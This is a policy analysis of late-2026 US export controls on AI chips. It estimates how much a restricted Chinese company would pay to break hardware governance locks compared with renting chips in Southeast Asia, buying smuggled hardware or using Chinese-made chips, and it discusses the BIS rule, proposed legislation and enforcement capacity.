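An operator in Johor has almost the same costs as the attacker. It buys the chip, hosts it for two years and is left with a used one, which on these assumptions costs it $35,512, or about $2.03 an hour. If operators compete for customers, the rent can't stay far above that. Call the operator's profit m per chip, and the rent over two years is:

pT = (a − r) + hT + m

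Putting this into the formula for F* cancels the hardware and the hosting:

F* = N(m − v)

Breaking its own chips saves an attacker only the profit it would have paid an operator, so the most it would pay for a method is that profit minus the cost of the work on each chip. SemiAnalysis puts the annual return on most large four- and five-year contracts in the teens of percent, so the profit isn't trivial, but much of it goes to lenders and investors. An attacker has to finance its chips too, which the formula leaves out. At 10% a year on the chips' average value, financing would cost about $4,500 a chip and reduce F* at $3 an hour from $160 million to about $115 million.

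If operators charged Chinese customers 50 cents an hour more than everyone else, F* would rise by about $88 million, because the attacker avoids paying that premium.

A cap on renting changes what a company gains by breaking chips. Suppose a company wants 20,000 chips but can rent only 10,000. If it breaks another 10,000, it gains the value of the extra computing. That value replaces the rent in the formula, because the company couldn't have rented those chips. If the computing is worth $5 per chip-hour, F* would be about $510 million for the second 10,000 chips, even if the first 10,000 rent for only $2.

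However, a chip-hour may be worth much less to the company than the market rent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that rents rose in 2026 while the prices AI companies charge their customers fell. A developer that mainly sells access to its model may therefore do without the extra chips.

### How good are the assumptions?

Only the purchase price and the rent have sources. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the chip rental company Spheron, gives a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100 card in July 2026, excluding the server. The assumed $35,000 is low for a complete system if the card is near the top of that range. Raising it to $45,000 would lower F* by $100 million, to about $15 million at October's rent of $2.74.

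The assumed resale value of $10,000 for a two-year-old H100 could be too low. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rates they had agreed two or three years before, so old chips were holding their value. If a two-year-old H100 sold for $20,000, F* would rise by $100 million. A plausible error in either price could therefore change F* by about as much as its total value at $2.74.

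The length of use also matters. Over four years, even with no resale value at the end, F* would be about $130 million at a rent of $2. But this assumes the renter pays $2 throughout, and a renter on shorter contracts could pay less if rents fell. An owner that bought H100s in late 2026 would end the four years with technology about eight years old.

### Blackwell chips

The margin between rent and cost was much wider for Blackwell chips. CFi.CN calculates that a cloud company could earn back the price of a B200 in about nine months at the rents of early December 2026. Nine months at $8.92 an hour comes to about $59,000. This fits reported purchase prices, since Datasection paid about $54,000 a chip. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) gives figures for the Malaysian cluster that work out at about $69,000 for each B200. (The investment newsletter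 Temple 8 gives $40,000 for a B200 in late 2025.)

This estimate uses the $69,000 price for a Blackwell chip and assumes a resale value of $20,000, roughly the same share of the price as for the H100. A Blackwell chip uses about a third more power than an H100 once cooling is included, so hosting is assumed to cost $0.80 an hour. If tampering takes $1,000 of work per chip, renting is cheaper than breaking when the rental price is below $3.65 an hour.

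| B200 rent per hour | F* if the company must buy 10,000 chips | F* if it already holds them |
|---|---|---|
| $3.09 (Datasection contract) | below zero | $390 million |
| $5.95 (early December price less a third) | $400 million | $890 million |
| $8.92 (early December price) | $920 million | $1.4 billion |

The middle row is the best guess for a two-year contract signed in early December. It uses the discount on one-year H100 contracts in late 2025. That discount may have shrunk when chips became scarce. The bottom row applies only to a company that would otherwise pay short-term prices for two years.

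On these figures, breaking B200s could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company that can buy them at the ordinary price. But a restricted company would have to pay black-market prices, which were about $350,000 per B300 in early November. Renting a B300 for two years at the late-November price costs about $190,000. Even if the method of breaking the chip were free, buying and breaking one would be cheaper than renting only if the used chip could be sold for more than about $175,000.

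Some companies evidently bought smuggled chips at that price anyway. They may have been unable to rent enough, or may have expected to use the chips for more than two years. Buyers who need secrecy would also pay more than the rent.

### Chips the attacker already holds

A company that already holds governed chips has paid for them whether or not it breaks them. If the chips are useless to it while locked and it can't sell them, a − r drops out of the formula. For 10,000 H100s, this raises F* by $250 million, to about $235 million at a rent of $2 and $410 million at $3.

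Suppose the US allowed a Chinese company to buy 10,000 chips with operating licences and later refused to renew the licences. The company would own a building full of hardware that ran at 1% of its normal speed. Even with rents at $2, a method that cost $100 million would save it about $135 million, or 39% of what it would otherwise spend on renting:

rent: 10,000 × $35,040 ≈ $350 million

breaking: $100 million + 10,000 × ($1,000 + $10,512) ≈ $215 million

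The saving shrinks if the company has another use for the locked chips. If it could sell them for $15,000 each, breaking them would mean giving up $150 million. But it might also be able to sell the chips after unlocking and using them, and a price of $10,000 each would add $100 million to F*.

A mechanism therefore needs more protection on chips sold legally to a restricted company than on chips the company would have to buy from smugglers. Petrie's off-switch is meant to withstand a $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget is well above F* for H100s in every case so far. For B200s the attacker already has, F* reaches $1.4 billion at the short-term rents of early December 2026, so Petrie's target would be too low if those rents lasted two years.

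### The chance of being cut off

A renter can lose its chips before the contract ends, which adds an expected cost to the rent. If breaking is the dearer route, the chance of being cut off has to reach a certain level before the answer reverses:

chance needed = extra cost of breaking ÷ loss if cut off

Suppose renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and a method for breaking 10,000 of them costs $100 million. Breaking then costs $46,512 a chip, which is $11,472 more than renting. If the operator cuts the renter off after a year and keeps the renter's 25% prepayment, the renter loses $8,760 a chip. Even if this loss were certain, it would not by itself make renting more expensive than breaking.

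The renter also loses computing time. Assume that each chip-hour is worth $5 to it, so an hour without a chip costs it $3 after subtracting the rent it no longer pays. If it finds replacements at the same price after three months, the delay costs $6,570 a chip:

$11,472 ÷ ($8,760 + $6,570) ≈ 75%

Breaking would be the better choice only if the renter expected more than a 75% chance of being cut off. That threshold would fall to 33% if the renter couldn't find any replacement for the second year. The table adds a case at October's rent in which the method of breaking costs $150 million, only slightly too much to be worth buying.

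| What happens after the cut-off | $2.00 rent, $100 million method | $2.74 rent, $150 million method |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement after three months | 75% | 21% |
| No replacement for the second year | 33% | 11% |

When renting chips abroad and tampering with governed chips cost nearly the same, a modest risk that the rental will be cancelled is enough to make tampering the better option. The risk has to be much larger to change the choice when renting is clearly cheaper.

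Too few rentals are known to show how often operators cut off Chinese customers. Oracle cancelled Tencent's contract, and Alibaba may lose the use of chips that Megaspeed's subsidiary ran for it, but reporters are more likely to hear about deals that go wrong. The risk is now much easier to judge for large existing rentals, because under the November rule an operator can't lawfully continue unless it obtains a licence by 17 February 2027. The chance of being cut off therefore depends mainly on whether BIS grants the licence and whether the operator obeys the rule.

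Customers can limit the loss by prepaying less or signing shorter contracts, though operators have had little reason to agree while chips were scarce. A company could also divide its rental among several operators, which would make losing all of it at once less likely but training a single large model harder.

The search for a way to break the chips may fail, and then the company has spent the money and still has to rent. If the search has a 50% chance of success and the company waits for the result before buying chips, it should spend at most half of F*. At a rent of $3, that is $80 million instead of $160 million.

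### Where the comparison stops working

The need for secrecy can rule out renting at any price. A military laboratory, for example, has to choose between broken chips and Chinese-made ones, whatever the rent in Johor. A commercial company would instead pay some premium for privacy. If that premium were 50 cents an hour, F* would rise by $88 million, just as it would if the operator charged 50 cents more.

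Taking time into account usually strengthens the case for renting. If finding a way to break the chips takes the first six months of a two-year project, they do only 18 months of useful work. At $3 an hour, F* falls from $160 million to about $55 million, assuming the company bought the chips at the start. But a renter may have to wait too. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that half of the operators it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

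F* also grows in proportion to the number of chips. On the H100 assumptions and at a rent of $3, INF Tech, with about 2,300 chips, would pay at most $37 million for a method. An attacker with 100,000 chips would pay up to $1.6 billion. The formula assumes that the company can get any number of chips without affecting their price. Anyone trying to buy or rent 100,000 at once would probably raise the price, especially on the black market.

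A state may pay for a method even if it doesn't expect to save money. It might want to preserve access to computing power in a crisis, or learn how to attack similar chips elsewhere. If it then gave the method to its companies, F would be zero for them. They would break chips whenever the rent exceeded $2.08 an hour, and at October's rent of $2.74 they would save about $11,500 on each H100 they could buy at the ordinary price.

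## Does closing the cloud route make tampering more attractive?

Closing the cloud route makes tampering more attractive, though probably not by much at first. A company that can't rent chips abroad has more reason to pay for a way to break governed ones, but it will try easier ways of getting computing power first. The clearest shift since the BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 has been towards Chinese-made chips. Few chips have a mechanism that anyone would need to break yet, so any effect on tampering is still a forecast.

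### How much a ban could add

In the earlier H100 example, a company would pay up to $115 million for a method of breaking 10,000 chips when the rent was $2.74 an hour. Each extra dollar of rent adds about $175 million to that limit:

$1 × 10,000 chips × 17,520 hours ≈ $175 million

The rule can make renting slower and more expensive even if operators don't change their quoted prices. An operator that has to apply for a licence will pass on the cost, and its customer may wait months for the decision. A customer that hides behind a front company has to pay for the front and risks losing its prepayment if someone finds out.

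Even after a complete ban on rentals, the company would compare breaking chips with its cheapest remaining alternative, which limits how much more it would pay for a method. Suppose Chinese-made chips cost the equivalent of $3.50 an hour per H100, and an hour of computing is worth $5 to the company. (Both figures are invented.) The ban would then raise the most the company would pay from $115 million to about $248 million. That maximum would reach $510 million only if the company couldn't get Chinese-made chips either.

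### Where would the demand go first?

The closest substitute for a large rental in Johor is another rental. A company that needs 10,000 H100s to run a finished model could rent them from 14 unconnected operators and stay below the rule's threshold with each. It would need 14 contracts instead of one, but it wouldn't have to tamper with any chips.

A Chinese company could use data centres in the United States to train a single large model, which is hard to split up in this way. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. But a company that has just seen Oracle cancel Tencent's contract under government pressure may not want to depend on an American site.

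The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may switch to training models at home and running them abroad, the reverse of what many did before the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Running a model abroad suits small rentals below the threshold. Training at home would increase demand for advanced chips inside China, where US inspectors can't go and tampering is safest.

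Chips that the US allows Nvidia to sell to China could meet some of that demand. The Trump administration had approved some sales, but Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy of selling H200s because it gives China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have and is hard to enforce.

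An H200 doesn't need an operating licence, so its owner has no lock to break. Closing the cloud route would make tampering most attractive if the US sold China governed chips as a replacement for renting. Buyers would then have locked chips in their own buildings, already paid for. With renting closed and Chinese-made chips at $3.50 an hour, the owner of 10,000 locked H100s that it couldn't resell would pay up to about $500 million for a way to unlock them.

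Smuggled chips also work without any tampering, and the rule may affect their supply in two opposite ways. Operators that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and some of the buyers could be smugglers, since a B300 sold for far more in China than elsewhere in November. But Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Servers that don't reach those countries can't be rented out there or smuggled from there to China.

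Among the alternatives, the evidence is strongest for Chinese-made chips. By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets to them. Two weeks earlier, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had said on an earnings call that "over the longer run" all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips. Alibaba also designs its own chips, and in September its chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China.

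Tampering is the least attractive option for now because there is so little to tamper with. An operator can simply delete Nvidia's monitoring software, and Congress hasn't yet passed the Chip Security Act. Even the Act might not change much. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would accept facility inspections or company attestations instead of location signals from the chip. If inspections were the only check, a smuggler would have to fool an inspector rather than tamper with the chip.

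### What happened in November and December 2026

Chinese companies first tried to rent more chips abroad. On 12 November, four days before BIS filed the rule, Reuters reported that they were looking for Nvidia capacity outside China because they feared new restrictions (The Business Times, 2026, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*). The report said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity. Some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller developers were considering the same.

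The report relied on three unnamed people and gave no amounts, so perhaps much of the rush was only talk. Anyone who did reserve a large cluster gained little time, because the grace period for existing rentals ends on 17 February 2027.

Once the rule was public, Tencent and Alibaba expected to have less computing power. Lau said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned the next day that it could affect some of its plans for overseas data centres. These statements carry more weight than anonymous reports because the companies were telling investors about their own business. Neither said how many chips it expected to lose.

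SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which doesn't explain how the firm arrived at the figure. It is nearly twice the value of Tencent's cancelled contract with Oracle. If all of it were three-year rentals of B200s at about $3.09 an hour, the rent implied by Datasection's contract, it would cover:

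$12.58 billion ÷ ($3.09 × 26,280 hours) ≈ 155,000 chips

These would equal nearly 390,000 H100s, more than a third of what Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad. But some of the customers may not be Chinese, and companies may resume delayed business if BIS grants licences.

The evidence is much weaker for the estimate that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built, because it comes from the one anonymous former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa. That person also thought that about half of the power was reserved for Chinese clients, so "up to half" amounts to assuming that every Chinese project could fail.

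Other people in the industry told Mustaffa that the effect would be uneven, because some Malaysian data centres already have a broad range of clients or run social media and online shops. A lot of investment could be affected. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit, 35% of all the investment it approved.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Its public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

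The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which nobody restricts. Nanos and colleagues think many of the machines are AI servers because the figures for Indonesia and Malaysia imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. That is a good argument for some smuggling on a large scale, but it doesn't get to 1.5 gigawatts. They put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, with eight Blackwell chips in each and 2.7 kilowatts per chip including cooling:

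$11 billion ÷ $400,000 = 27,500 servers

27,500 × 8 × 2.7 kW ≈ 600,000 kW, or 0.6 gigawatts

The rest must come from earlier years or from the firm's private sources, which outsiders can't check. Some of the servers may also have contained H200s that the US had approved for sale.

If SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is right and includes cooling, it would power about 750,000 H100s, or 560,000 Blackwell chips with the computing power of 1.4 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips in spring 2026 was about 450,000 H100-equivalents. On SemiAnalysis's figure, smuggling may already supply as much computing power as renting, which makes it a more realistic fallback for a company that loses its rental. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States, which a halt in shipments to Southeast Asia wouldn't stop.

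These figures cover lost rentals, unbuilt data centres and chips that work as soon as someone plugs them in, so none of them measures tampering. A rise in tampering would probably appear first as a market for unlocking services or a price gap between locked and unlocked chips, and neither can exist until someone sells locked chips.

### Closing the route by law

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want Congress to settle whether BIS can regulate chip rentals. The House passed its version in January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate bill. Supporters argue that a chip gives a Chinese developer the same computing power in Johor as in Shenzhen. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that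 can't import chips.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate text is too narrow because it covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. A developer could train the same model on a "platform" service, in which the cloud company also provides and manages the training software. IAPS wants the Senate text to cover both. The House text appears to also cover finished software used over the internet, which could let BIS control who uses American AI models.

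IAPS estimates that renting could increase China's computing power by at least 60% in 2026. It uses 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, the low end of a published range, so it must assume that China has only about 1.1 million from other sources. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million chips inside China in spring 2026, and on that basis the same rentals would add 37%, which is still large enough to justify concern.

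Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act could answer the worry about tampering by saying that the US can close the cloud route and strengthen the mechanisms that govern the chips at the same time. But Congress has been moving faster on the chips than on the cloud. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named the three chip bills that senators expected to add to the defence bill in July: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as "on the way" on 4 December. Until it passes, the limits on renting depend on an interim rule that BIS can revise.

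### Keeping the route open under supervision

The opposing view is that renting is the safest way for a Chinese company to use American chips because, as GovAI argues, an operator can still cut off a renter. Supervised renting would also keep down the amount worth spending on tampering. In the H100 example, that amount would rise by about $53 million if reporting and audits added 30 cents an hour to the rent. Closing the cloud route altogether would raise it by $133 million, using the hypothetical price for Chinese-made chips.

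The drawback of this policy is that Chinese developers get the computing power, and a Malaysian operator may be less willing than Oracle to cut them off when the US government asks. Saving money on tamper resistance is a poor reason to let a developer train a model that the US wants to stop it from training. The argument is stronger for uses that worry the US less, such as running an existing commercial model.

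BIS could adopt much of this approach without a new law. It considers licences for large rentals case by case, so it could approve some on condition that the operator reports each customer's use. How much of the cloud route stays open will depend on those decisions. In early December 2026, there was no public record of how BIS was making them.

### Pushing customers towards Huawei and Alibaba

Critics warn that broad limits create customers for Nvidia's Chinese competitors, chiefly Huawei and Alibaba. Analysts and industry leaders in China told Chan that tighter controls would speed up the country's efforts to make its own chips. Buyers outside China, such as an operator in Johor that can't get its Nvidia order shipped, may also start to consider Huawei. In *AI Export Controls*, which discusses an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act, the American Action Forum accepts that such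 limits would hinder adversaries but warns that they could also hold back AI development in the United States.

Lau's remarks support the warning only in part. Lau praised the progress of Chinese chips, but also expected Tencent's training to fall behind schedule, which would be unlikely if those chips could already replace Nvidia's. Beijing was also steering buyers away from foreign chips before the rule, by banning them from state-funded data centres in 2025. The rule has probably sped up a move to Chinese chips that would have happened anyway.

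Better and cheaper Chinese chips reduce what a company would pay to break an American one, whereas the ban itself increases it. In the H100 example, if the cost of Chinese chips fell from $3.50 to $2.50 an hour, the most a company would pay for a tampering method would drop from $248 million to about $73 million, even with renting completely closed. The US would have lost a market, but its chip mechanisms would need less protection.

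### Can BIS enforce the rule?

All of this depends on how well BIS can enforce its rental restrictions. If a developer could keep renting through a front company for an extra 50 cents an hour, it would rent H100s at $3.24 an hour rather than pay $3.50 for Chinese-made chips, and the most it would spend on tampering with governed chips would rise by only $88 million. Weak enforcement of the rental rule would therefore give developers less reason to tamper than strict enforcement would.

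BIS may lack capacity. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists the bureau's capacity among the open questions about the rule. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes a bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts to its budget. The rule also gives BIS more work, because most shipments to five countries now need licences even when the buyers are harmless.

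Front companies take much longer to investigate. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a huge buyer of Nvidia hardware, in 2024 and didn't blacklist it until November 2026. A front company that rents 1,000 chips from a data centre in Osaka would be far harder to notice.

BIS can make up for some of this by frightening companies into checking their own customers. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that fines are rising while the government provides less training and outreach. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise reports that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and talking less with industry. This is risky when a rule has terms as unclear as "linked data centers". If operators can't get an answer from BIS, cautious ones may turn away lawful customers, and less scrupulous ones may settle for their own reading of the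 rule.

So far private companies have gone further than the rule requires. The rule allows licensed shipments to Southeast Asia, but Dell and Supermicro have told buyers in four countries that Nvidia won't let their orders ship. Banks have reportedly paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. If shipments resume, BIS will have to rely on suppliers and operators to find out who is really renting the chips.
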